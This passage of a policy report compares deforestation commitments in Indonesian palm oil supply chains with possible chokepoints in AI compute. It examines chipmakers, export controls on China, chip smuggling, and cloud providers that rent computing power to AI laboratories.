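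The result for mill owners is more reliable, because clearing in the two groups followed parallel trends before the commitments. But its standard error is 0.67 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.2 points. That range includes an effect as large as the 0.66 points that Heilmayr and colleagues estimated for the soy pact, though the two studies' rates are not strictly comparable.

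The result for refiners bears more directly on the chokepoint theory because it tests whether a buyer can change what its suppliers do. It is also weaker, because the two groups had not followed parallel trends and only 27 concessions supplied refiners without a commitment. As the policies cover more of a market, fewer growers remain for comparison.

Those remaining growers may also have responded to the policies. Stigler and colleagues calculate that a link between a mill and a refining company had only a 47 percent chance of lasting into the next year. A grower whose mill sells to an uncommitted refiner today may therefore avoid clearing forest in case they need a committed one next year. If many growers did this, the comparison would miss part of the policies' effect. The researchers repeated the analysis with concessions less likely to have responded, and the results either confirmed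 the original finding or were inconclusive.

In 2022, SEI had reported that exporters with commitments had 70 percent of their competitors' deforestation risk per tonne. Robert Heilmayr, who led the research, called this the first clear evidence of a link. Trase's later figures show no such advantage, with 0.27 hectares cleared per thousand tonnes for exporters with commitments and 0.23 for the rest. Heilmayr co-wrote both the later analysis and the study by Stigler and colleagues. Comparisons between exporters are weaker evidence than the 2026 study, because an exporter can lower its risk just by buying where little forest remains.

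The policies may have more effect when growers again have a strong reason to clear forest. Indonesia's oil palm concessions still contain 2.4 million hectares of intact forest, according to Trase. Clearing for palm oil has risen only slightly so far, from 30,956 hectares of forest in 2024 to 31,073 in 2025, according to TheTreeMap, a forest-mapping organisation whose data Mongabay reports.

### Separate policies compared with soy's shared rule

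Under the soy pact, a farm that went on the common list lost every signatory as a buyer at once. Palm oil refiners each investigate a grower separately, and it often took a year for all the main ones to reach a decision. Meanwhile, the grower could keep selling to the slower refiners. The average mill sold to 2.2 refining companies a year, so many mills already had a second customer. Separate policies also give each refiner a reason to wait, since the first to suspend a supplier may lose the oil to a rival.

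Oil palm's slow growth adds to the difficulty. Soy farmers can harvest within months of planting, but an oil palm takes two to five years to bear fruit, so the refiner has to act against a plantation that may not yet sell anything. Ten groups were responsible for about 39,500 hectares of clearing and peatland development in 2019. Three of them owned no mills and had no trade with the refiners that could be suspended, and ten Kate and colleagues could not establish where their fruit went.

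On paper, the palm oil policies are stricter than the soy pact in one respect, because a refiner can suspend a whole corporate group, while the soy list blocked individual properties. But like the pact, they usually apply to one crop, so a company can clear forest for timber, coconut or sugarcane and still sell palm oil to most buyers with deforestation pledges. Mongabay names Unilever and Hershey as exceptions that apply their standards across commodities. Unilever also bars some companies that do not yet supply it.

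Separate policies probably carry less legal and political risk than a joint pact. Competition authorities have less reason to object when each refiner decides alone. Mato Grosso withdrew tax breaks from members of the soy pact; without a palm oil pact, a government could not penalise refiners for membership, though it could still penalise them for their individual policies. *Goal-Based Private Sustainability Governance and Its Paradoxes* counts almost 300 companies with commitments on palm oil, so if one refiner dropped its policy, the others' policies would not end. But they would then compete with a refiner that could buy the palm oil they refuse.

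### Oil bought through middlemen

Zu Ermgassen and colleagues examined how the traders that handle the top 60 percent of exports buy four commodities. They count a mill that presses fruit from its own plantation as a direct source, even when the trader does not own the mill. The table compares the shares for soy and palm oil from the opening section with those for cattle and cocoa. It again includes only traders whose supply the researchers could mostly classify.

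| Commodity | Share bought indirectly | Usual middlemen |
|---|---|---|
| Soy from South America | 12 to 42 percent | Cooperatives and grain dealers |
| Palm oil from Indonesia | 15 to 90 percent | Fruit dealers and mills that buy from them |
| Live cattle from Brazil | 94 to 99 percent | Ranches that buy in cattle from other ranches |
| Cocoa from Côte d'Ivoire | 100 percent | Cooperatives and local buyers |

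Soy has the lowest shares of indirect purchases because many soy farms are large enough for a trader to deal with directly. In Indonesia, smallholders grow 34 percent of the palm fruit, and most independent smallholders sell to local dealers who combine fruit from several farms. A cooperative can at least show roughly where its fruit comes from. However, cooperatives supplied only 4 to 7 percent of each palm oil trader's purchases, compared with 29 to 76 percent for cocoa.

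The wide range for palm oil reflects different business models. Sinar Mas gets 39 percent of its supply from its own mills, which take nine-tenths of their fruit from company plantations and smallholders tied to them. Musim Mas gets 90 percent of its supply from other companies' mills, with 40 percent of its total supply coming from those mills' own plantations and 50 percent from independent smallholders. Fruit that Musim Mas's own mills buy from outsiders brings its indirect share to about 53 percent. Apical, the main refining business of Royal Golden Eagle, reported that 71 percent of its supply came from plantations that did not belong to the mills selling the oil.

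The true shares may be higher for some traders. Where a company did not report where outside mills got their fruit, zu Ermgassen and colleagues assumed that all traceable oil came from the mills' own plantations, but some of it may have come from smallholders whose farms the mills had mapped.

Refiners buy this way because it is cheap and flexible. They often commit to a supplier for three to nine months, but they also make one-off purchases when supplies run low or they find a bargain. In those deals, the seller often provides the list of supplying mills only after the sale, too late for the refiner to refuse. By then the oil usually can't be separated by farm, because each mill presses fruit from many farms together.

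Indirect suppliers often carry more deforestation risk than direct ones, though the evidence comes from other commodities. In Brazil, ranches that supplied committed slaughterhouses indirectly were 1.42 times as likely to clear forest as direct suppliers. Four of six cocoa traders had higher risk in the supply that did not come through cooperatives. Palm oil companies do not publish enough data for the same comparison. In the soy pact, only 45 percent of traders wrote its terms into their contracts for indirect purchases, so the pact's coverage of about 90 percent overstated what buyers checked.

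Zu Ermgassen and colleagues consider six remedies, and each has a drawback.

- Buying directly gives a trader more control, but it can exclude smallholders and local dealers.
- Asking suppliers to check their own suppliers costs the trader little, but it leaves the work to companies with fewer resources.
- Certification spares the trader from monitoring each grower. However, certified palm oil plantations reduced illegal clearing while farmers cleared more elsewhere, so overall deforestation hardly changed.
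- Tracing every purchase to the farm identifies offenders but is slow. Musim Mas raised its share of fruit traced to the plantation from 49 percent in 2019 to 66 percent in 2020.
- Publishing supply data lets outsiders check a company's claims. If only the leading companies do it, refused goods can go to the others.
- Working with everyone in a region covers direct and indirect suppliers alike, but it needs money and government support. A group of large consumer brands spent only $9 million a year on such programmes.

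The researchers favour combining these methods, and they want governments to publish more of the trade data they already hold.

The case of First Borneo Group, a plantation company, shows how fruit gets past the checks. Satellite monitoring detected more than 3,600 hectares of forest loss between 2023 and 2025 in areas linked to the group. The group has no mills in some regions where it is expanding, so it sells fruit to other companies. Investigators followed one delivery to a mill more than 350 kilometres away by road, far outside the area around the mill that a refiner would normally watch. After campaigners presented the evidence, some mills said they would stop buying from the group.

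### Hidden owners

Suspending a corporate group works only if the refiner knows which companies belong to it. Trase could not identify the owners of about a third of Indonesia's mill capacity, and only about a third of plantation estates held the final land title that makes ownership traceable. Campaigners use the term "shadow companies" for businesses that share an owner with a known group but do not appear in its accounts. If a refiner suspends one company, that company's owner can keep selling through another.

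The largest disputed case concerns the Fangiono family. TheTreeMap attributes about a third of Indonesia's palm oil deforestation in 2025, or roughly 10,000 hectares, to companies linked to the family. According to Nusantara Atlas, TheTreeMap's monitoring platform, these companies also led the expansion of plantations into Papua, in the country's far east. Mongabay lists First Resources, a palm oil company with its own NDPE policy, among the businesses linked to the family.

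In 2021, environmental groups complained to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, the industry's main certification body, that First Resources had not disclosed its relationship with some of the others. The Roundtable dismissed the complaint in 2025 and ruled that First Resources had not broken the Roundtable's membership rules. Many refiners use the Roundtable's definition of a corporate group, so a narrow definition weakens their policies too. Applying a broader definition would require evidence of who controls each company, which is hard to get when owners register in secrecy jurisdictions.

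### Refiners and customers outside the policies

Eight of the 25 largest refiners in Indonesia and Malaysia had no NDPE policy in 2020 or barely carried theirs out. They needed customers who set no requirements on deforestation, and the largest importers of Indonesian palm oil had few such requirements. India bought 10.8 million tonnes of crude palm oil in 2019, and refiners without NDPE policies used 71 percent of it.

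That figure overstates how much of India's oil escaped scrutiny, because exporters with policies supplied 49 percent of India's imports. Exporters without policies supplied 26 percent, and the seller of the remaining 25 percent was unknown. Ten Kate and colleagues therefore estimate that between 2.8 and 5.5 million tonnes came from exporters without policies.

European buyers have lost influence here as well. The European Union's share of Indonesian palm oil exports fell from 17 percent in 2013 to 10 percent in 2022. That year, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom together took 9 percent of Indonesia's production, and 98 percent of that came from companies with deforestation commitments. Palm oil sold in Indonesia, China and India was linked to about twice as much deforestation per tonne as palm oil sent to the European Union. Those three markets accounted for three-quarters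 of the total.

The European Union's deforestation regulation will therefore put little pressure on the growers who are still clearing. Stigler and colleagues expect most oil from Indonesia's industrial concessions to meet the regulation's 2020 cut-off date, because growers cleared the land much earlier. Importers may still struggle to prove that their oil complies when a mill has mixed in fruit from unmapped farms.

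The Indonesian government has also created a large domestic market by requiring fuel companies to blend palm oil into diesel. It planned for 9.6 billion litres of palm diesel in 2020, which would have used about 18 percent of national palm oil production. It set no environmental conditions for the refiners that supplied the fuel. Darmex Agro, BEST Group and Tunas Baru Lampung were to supply 19 percent of the planned volume. Darmex expected to use almost all of its refining capacity for diesel, and Tunas Baru Lampung was building another refinery mainly for the same market.

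Refiners with NDPE policies received the other 81 percent, so palm diesel does not in itself bypass those policies. But it weakens them by guaranteeing demand for refiners that lack them. The domestic market as a whole took 44 percent of Indonesia's production in 2022, up from 32 percent in 2018. In July 2026, the government began raising the required blend from 40 to 50 percent palm diesel, according to Jagran Josh's *Indonesia Palm Oil Policy 2027* (2026). Indonesia's palm oil association, GAPKI, expects the change to reduce exports, according to Outlook Business' *Indonesia’s Palm Oil Industry Outlines 2027 Policy Shifts At GLOBOIL India 2026* (2026). Foreign brands would then have less influence over the crop.

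### The state export company

The Indonesian government is also entering the palm oil business. *Indonesia Legalizes Palm Oil Plantation Seizures* (Rohmah, 2025) reports that the government confiscated plantations it considered illegal and gave a state company, Agrinas Palma Nusantara, more than 833,000 hectares to manage. That is about 5 percent of the area in Trase's ownership study. Agrinas belongs to Danantara, Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund.

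On 20 May 2026, President Prabowo Subianto announced that exports of palm oil, coal and ferroalloys would go through another Danantara company, Danantara Sumberdaya Indonesia (DSI). Argus Media's *Indonesia to route key commodity exports via state firm* (2026) describes the original design, in which a state company would be the only seller to foreign buyers and would negotiate contracts, arrange shipping and receive payment. Prabowo's stated aims were to stop exporters from under-reporting the value of their sales, which he said had cost Indonesia $908 billion between 1991 and 2024, and to keep their foreign earnings in the country.

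Argus expected the state to take full control by September. But on the day of the announcement, Danantara's chief executive said that from June to December exporters would only have to report their transactions, according to Okezone's *Transaksi Ekspor Batu Bara hingga CPO Wajib Dilaporkan Mulai Juni 2026* (2026). A trade ministry regulation then restricted exports of crude palm oil and several related products to state companies from 1 January 2027, according to Gulf News' *Indonesia introduces new palm oil export rules ahead of 2027 shift* (2026).

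*Indonesia to scale back commodity export centralisation* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) reported in June that the government was already moving from centralised sales to closer monitoring. The government confirmed the change in November. DSI will now check contracts and draft export declarations before they go to customs, according to *Oil palm farmers fear added burden from Danantara export fee* (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Exporters will still negotiate and deal directly with their buyers, the trade minister said in *Trade Minister Confirms No Changes in Export Procedures Amid New Intermediary Introduction* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026).

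By early December 2026, the reporting phase had begun but the compulsory checks had not. DSI had tested its online system with 110 exporters of the three commodities, covering 85 percent of palm oil exports by value, according to The Jakarta Post's *DSI appeals for market confidence amid fee uncertainty* (2026). A company press release of 4 December, ACN Newswire's *Danantara Sumberdaya Indonesia strengthens export oversight to maximize downstreaming benefits* (2026), still gave 1 January as the starting date.

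DSI has proposed a fee of 0.5 percent of the export value, plus 2.5 million rupiah (about $136) per contract. A smallholders' union quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesia plans fee of 0.5% of export value of palm oil* puts the 0.5 percent fee at about $5 a tonne and fears that buyers will deduct it from what they pay farmers. Malaysian palm oil prices rose on the news because traders expected some buyers to switch.

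The effect on buyers who demand traceable oil can only be inferred. Under the original plan, DSI would have been a chokepoint covering all legal exports, which no group of refiners has achieved. The government could have required plantation coordinates for every shipment and closed the outside route through exports, though not through domestic sales. But nothing in its stated aims suggests it intended to.

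Without such a rule, a single seller would probably have weakened the NDPE policies. A food company can now buy from a refiner that publishes a list of its mills, and switch to a competitor if the refiner ignores a grievance. With DSI as the only seller, the company could have switched only by buying from another country. It would also have needed DSI to keep each refiner's oil separate and pass on its records. If DSI had pooled the oil and paid everyone the same price, refiners would have had little commercial reason to turn away a grower who cleared forest.

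The narrower version leaves the contract between refiner and buyer in place, so it threatens the policies much less. DSI's president director, Luke Thomas Mahony, says the company will make exports easier to trace, according to JawaPos' *Mekanisme Ekspor Satu Pintu DSI Perkuat Posisi Kelapa Sawit Indonesia* (2026). To do that, it would need more than contracts and customs papers, which record the price, quantity and buyer but do not normally identify the plantation. The government has a separate traceability system, which it tested in 2024 on a Wilmar shipment from named estates, as JPNN's *Ditunjuk jadi Operator National Dashboard, PT Surveyor Indonesia Berhasil Ekspor HRPO* describes. Linking that system to the export records could help buyers prove where their oil came from.

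Mahony has also promised exporters that DSI will use their commercial data only to verify exports, according to JawaPos' *Danantara Ungkap Bocoran Tarif Izin Ekspor Sawit, Diperkirakan di Bawah USD 10* (2026). If DSI keeps that promise strictly, campaigners and foreign buyers will still depend on the mill lists that refiners choose to publish, even though the government will have a nearly complete record of who sells palm oil to whom.

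## AI chips: the makers of chips, memory and lithography machines

The supply chain for AI chips is far narrower than the chains for soy and palm oil. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and another manufactures most of the chips. If either refused to sell, its customers would have almost no other suppliers. So far, governments have imposed most of the restrictions on sales, mainly to keep the best chips out of China. Chipmakers would find it harder to refuse sales on safety grounds, because they would be turning away their largest customers.

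### Who makes what

ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies ASML as the only supplier and says the machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make chips that other companies design. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the more advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest.

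AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that this memory is in short supply, even though manufacturers are shifting production from consumer electronics to make more of it.

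Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics processors, the standard type of AI chip, at more than 90 percent, but that figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total, and almost four million of them came from its own TPU chips. TPUs alone therefore made up about a fifth of the world's total, so Nvidia's share was at most about 80 percent.

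| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100 percent (2024) |
| Contract manufacturing of advanced chips | TSMC | About 90 percent (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between them |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | At most about 80 percent of computing power sold (end of 2025) |
| Ownership of AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71 percent of computing power (end of 2025) |

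In soy, by comparison, six traders together accounted for 57 percent of Brazil's exports. But Nvidia's rivals are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Amazon's chip business has passed $20 billion a year, according to the broker GO Markets, though this includes processors for ordinary computing. Nvidia is still much larger. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $89.0 billion the quarter before.

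### What each company could refuse, and how soon it would matter

ASML could refuse to sell lithography machines to chip manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung. Their existing machines would keep running, so a chip shortage would develop over years, as they tried to expand or replace equipment. It would come sooner if ASML also withheld spare parts and repairs. But manufacturers use the same machines to make phone and laptop processors, so ASML can't restrict the supply of AI chips alone.

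TSMC could refuse to make AI chips for Nvidia, Broadcom and others. An advanced chip takes months to make, so deliveries would continue for a while after a refusal. TSMC knows whose design it is making, but usually not which data centre will use the chip. The memory makers are in a similar position. If one of them refused, the other two could in principle fill the gap, but they have little spare capacity during a shortage.

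Nvidia could stop deliveries soonest, and it knows more about the buyers. But it sells many of its chips to computer makers, which resell them in servers. The companies with the fewest competitors therefore know the least about who uses the chips.

None of these refusals would stop customers from using the chips they already have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the chips' useful life at several years, and OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A laboratory that lost its supply of new chips could keep running its models and training new ones, but it could not grow as planned.

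That loss would grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a laboratory had expected its total computing power to grow at the same rate, a complete cut-off of new chips would leave it with about half of what it had expected after nine months, 40 percent after a year and 16 percent after two. Its existing products might hardly be affected in that time, while its next models fell behind those of any rival that still received chips.

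### The case for compute as a point of control

Sastry and colleagues made an early case for governing AI through computing power, or compute, arguing that four properties make it easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models.

- It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas anyone with a copy of a file can pass it on.
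- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and knows how fast each one works.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, and new suppliers take a long time to enter.

They also describe ways to attach conditions to a sale. Limiting the connections between chips could stop a buyer from linking enough of them to train a frontier model. Under multiparty control, a large training run would need approval from more than one party. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and the paper's 19 contributors, several of them then at OpenAI, disagree about which are desirable.

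The paper describes several limits to chip controls. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Running one copy of a trained model also takes far less compute than training it, so chip controls can restrict training much better than they can restrict the use of a published or stolen model. Controls also give the people they exclude a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

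Events since 2024 have borne out the last warning. They have also shown that a general halt to chip sales would hit many users besides the leading AI laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. Google DeepMind probably used slightly under half of Google's five million. Excluding Meta, the leading laboratories therefore used at most about 40 percent of the world's AI compute.

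### Export controls on China

The United States has used the chokepoint since 2022 but has often changed its policy. The table combines histories from ABC News, Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* and Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | The rules extend to chips designed to fall just below the earlier limits, to parts of the Middle East, and to overseas companies with headquarters in China |
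| January 2025 | The Biden administration adopts a worldwide licence requirement |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, but reverses the decision three months later |
| May 2025 | The administration announces that it will not enforce the worldwide requirement |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States |
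| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers five more countries and large overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The administration took 18 months to replace the worldwide requirement it had declined to enforce. Meanwhile, according to Reuters, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they were not allowed to buy.

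The November rule is meant to close this outside route. It came as Trump was preparing to meet Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German stock-market article, lists the additional countries as Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. It puts the threshold at roughly the power of 750 H100s and says existing operators have 90 days to adjust. It also cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign capacity would have supplied half of China's growth in AI compute in 2027, and that the rule might halve that capacity. If both forecasts are right, the rule will remove about a quarter of the expected growth.

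Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though with considerable uncertainty. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to Reuters, smugglers send whole servers through intermediary companies in third countries. As with indirect sourcing in palm oil, this works because the company at the chokepoint does not deal directly with the other end of the chain.

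Legal sales may matter more. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned computing power equal to roughly a million H100s. The licences covered almost as much again if most of the approved chips were about as powerful as an H100. But approval does not guarantee delivery. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings* reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of chips to China in the quarter to October 2026. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be fewer than 100,000 chips.

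### Huawei's substitutes and what the controls achieved

Huawei has become China's main domestic alternative to Nvidia. By Epoch AI's count, it overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. Huawei has to manage without the newest manufacturing equipment. ASML has never delivered an EUV lithography machine to China because the Dutch government has withheld the export licence. Some analysts argue that a factory can make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently.

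This limits how far Huawei can replace what China cannot import. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei may be speeding up, since it says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time. The figure excludes rented and smuggled chips, but including them would not change it much. The Institute for Progress estimates that 23 percent of China's AI compute is abroad. If that was also true at the end of 2025, including the compute abroad would raise China's share to about 6.5 percent. A hundred thousand smuggled H100s would add half a percentage point.

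The controls probably explain part of this gap, but the figures cannot show how much. American technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the same years, which would have reduced China's share even under free trade. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* also cites a report that several Chinese laboratories are now releasing models once a year or less often, instead of every six months. The report appeared less than three weeks after the November rule, too soon to show much about that rule's effect.

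### Nvidia's position and its critics

For years, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips to China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had not knowingly diverted anything. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as tracing the problem to "our customers' customers' customer".

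Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also pointed out that newspapers had been reporting the diversion on their front pages when he denied it. Nvidia's defenders reply that the company may have lacked verified evidence and cannot follow every product after a sale.

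That defence is weaker now that Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia offered the tool as an option but opposed legislation that would make location checks compulsory. On 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing, it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 processors, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. It could detect that a server had been moved from Malaysia to China, but a location check alone cannot detect a Chinese company remotely using a server in Malaysia.

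Huang's older argument is that export controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. Huawei's lead over Nvidia in China supports this, as does the opening section's model of how outside suppliers grow. Critics of the H200 sales answer that American chips would help China modernise its army and narrow the American lead in AI. Both could be right, because controls can reduce China's computing power for several years while strengthening the company that will eventually supply its chips.

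Nvidia has also refused a customer on its own initiative, putting Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, on a no-sell list in June 2025. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had resisted checks on some of the chips in its data centres. The American government did not blacklist the company until November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company.

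A chipmaker can therefore cut off a customer on suspicion, without waiting for a court or a ministry. But Megaspeed was one buyer among many, and Nvidia was protecting itself against a breach of export law. Nvidia says governments should decide which chips may go to restricted countries, and how many.

### Refusing on safety grounds

Suppose campaigners asked chipmakers to stop supplying laboratories that trained frontier models without adequate safeguards. Unlike the soy traders, who refused to buy soy, chipmakers would be refusing to sell an input, and to customers responsible for much of their growth. Answering the opening section's six questions shows the effects of that difference.

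Nvidia alone would cover too little of the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used less than a quarter of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and other chip designers had supplied at least about a fifth of the total. By the opening section's arithmetic, those suppliers could meet most of the three laboratories' needs if their present customers bought from Nvidia instead. The swap would be slow because the laboratories would have to adapt their software and Google wants its TPUs for itself. But Google also trains frontier models, so a refusal by Nvidia could simply give Google an advantage.

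The fastest-growing alternative to Nvidia is chips that its customers design themselves. Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments in three months, though partly by moving to a more powerful chip, and it must have planned the increase long before. Google and Amazon still depend on TSMC to make their chips and on the same few memory makers as Nvidia. A refusal by TSMC would therefore cover almost every advanced AI chip made outside China, including those designed to reduce dependence on Nvidia.

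Chipmakers would also find it harder to know whom to refuse. Soy traders only had to check for past clearing, but a chipmaker would have to judge what a buyer, and often the customers who rent the chip from that buyer, will do with it over several years. Technical limits on clusters or training runs could solve part of this problem if they worked, because the chipmaker could then sell to everyone and restrict only the use.

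The soy traders' big customers pressed them to refuse soy from newly deforested land, whereas Nvidia's big customers would press it to keep selling chips. The political pressure on Nvidia in 2026 came from Congress and concerned China. Warren said at the hearing that she also wanted to rein in AI development, but she treated that as a separate question on which Americans disagree.

Employees might also apply pressure. Sastry and colleagues cite the protest by Google staff against Project Maven, a military AI contract from which the company then withdrew, and a 2019 survey in which many AI researchers said they would probably take action over projects they objected to. Giving up one contract was a much smaller sacrifice for Google than giving up its main customers would be for a chipmaker.

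Nvidia's accounts give an idea of that sacrifice. The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of its products in the quarter to October 2026, 52 percent of its revenue. In the last full financial year, one direct customer accounted for 22 percent of sales, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, though this customer may have been a distributor or server maker. Suppose, using an invented share, that a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales ended up serving the refused laboratories. Nvidia would then put $21.5 billion of revenue at risk each quarter, while refusing all the soy that broke the Amazon pact would have cost the traders about $15 million a year on the earlier estimate. China provided only 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, and the company's next forecast assumed no data-centre chip sales there.

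The shortage reduces the revenue a chipmaker would lose by refusing to supply one laboratory. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company forecast growth of about 70 percent for its next financial year and said supply limited the forecast. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell chips withheld from one laboratory to another buyer at about the same price. However, it could not replace its largest customers this way, and a laboratory it refused could still rent the chips from one of them.

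A joint refusal would also invite the accusation of a boycott that soy traders faced in Brazil. Even alone, a company with Nvidia's market share may have less legal freedom to refuse customers than a small one. Competition authorities were already looking for ways to bring more rivals into the chip and cloud markets when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

The companies at the narrowest stages also answer to different governments: ASML to the Netherlands, TSMC to Taiwan, and two of the memory makers to South Korea. In the United States, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told the hearing that losing the AI race was "not an option". Congress may well add new chip controls to its annual defence bill in December, but those would restrict sales to China. A chipmaker that withheld supply from American laboratories could expect many of the same politicians to oppose it.

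## Cloud providers that rent computing power to AI companies

A cloud provider rents out computing power from its own data centres, so it can switch off chips that an AI laboratory is using. If the laboratory has nowhere else to run its models, this could halt its products and research on the same day. When a chipmaker refuses to sell to a laboratory, by contrast, the laboratory keeps the chips it already has.

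This threat applies mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their computing power. Google and Meta own most of what they use, as does xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The companies that rent to Anthropic have also invested in it and sell competing models, so cutting it off would damage their investment and might look like an attack on a rival.

### How much the largest providers control

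Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Over the year, Google's market share rose by three percentage points and Amazon's fell by three. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) gives the shares of smaller providers.

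AI services make up only about a third of this market, so ownership of AI chips is a better guide than market share to who could cut off a laboratory's computing power. The table shows both. The chip figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are Epoch AI estimates repeated on longform.social.

| Provider | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | AI chips owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Approximate share of world total |
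|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 percent | 2.5 million | 12 percent |
| Microsoft | 19 percent | Just under 3.5 million | 17 percent |
| Google | 16 percent | 5 million | 25 percent |
| Oracle | 4 percent | Just over 1 million | 5 percent |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 percent | At least 550,000 | 3 percent |
| CoreWeave | 2 percent | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

CoreWeave is the best known of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) puts neoclouds at 5 percent of the whole cloud market in early 2026, with a much larger share of its AI segments. The five largest owners of AI chips still increased their share of computing power from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI (2026).

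Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned about 55 percent of the AI computing power in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent. If the three providers had jointly refused both laboratories, the owners of the other 45 percent could in theory have served them. Meta and Chinese companies owned about 16 points of that and were unlikely to rent it to a competitor, but the remaining 29 percent was still more than the two laboratories used.

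AI laboratories could not switch providers quickly, because other customers already have contracts for most of the chips. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which suggests that few chips were idle.

The laboratories could also outgrow the computing power available outside the three providers. Epoch AI works through a case in which the two leading laboratories start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their supply each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles to 40 percent in two and a half years. The 29 percent held outside the three providers could then no longer replace what those providers withheld, so the same joint refusal would begin to constrain the laboratories. By then, however, the providers would be turning away a far larger part of their business.

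### Who rents from whom

Epoch AI's two accounts of the laboratories' suppliers, together with Anthropic's stock-market filing, give this picture.

| Laboratory | Main sources of computing power | Ownership ties to providers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; more recently Google and Amazon | Microsoft is a shareholder |
| Anthropic | Google and Amazon; also Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave | Amazon, Google and Microsoft are shareholders |
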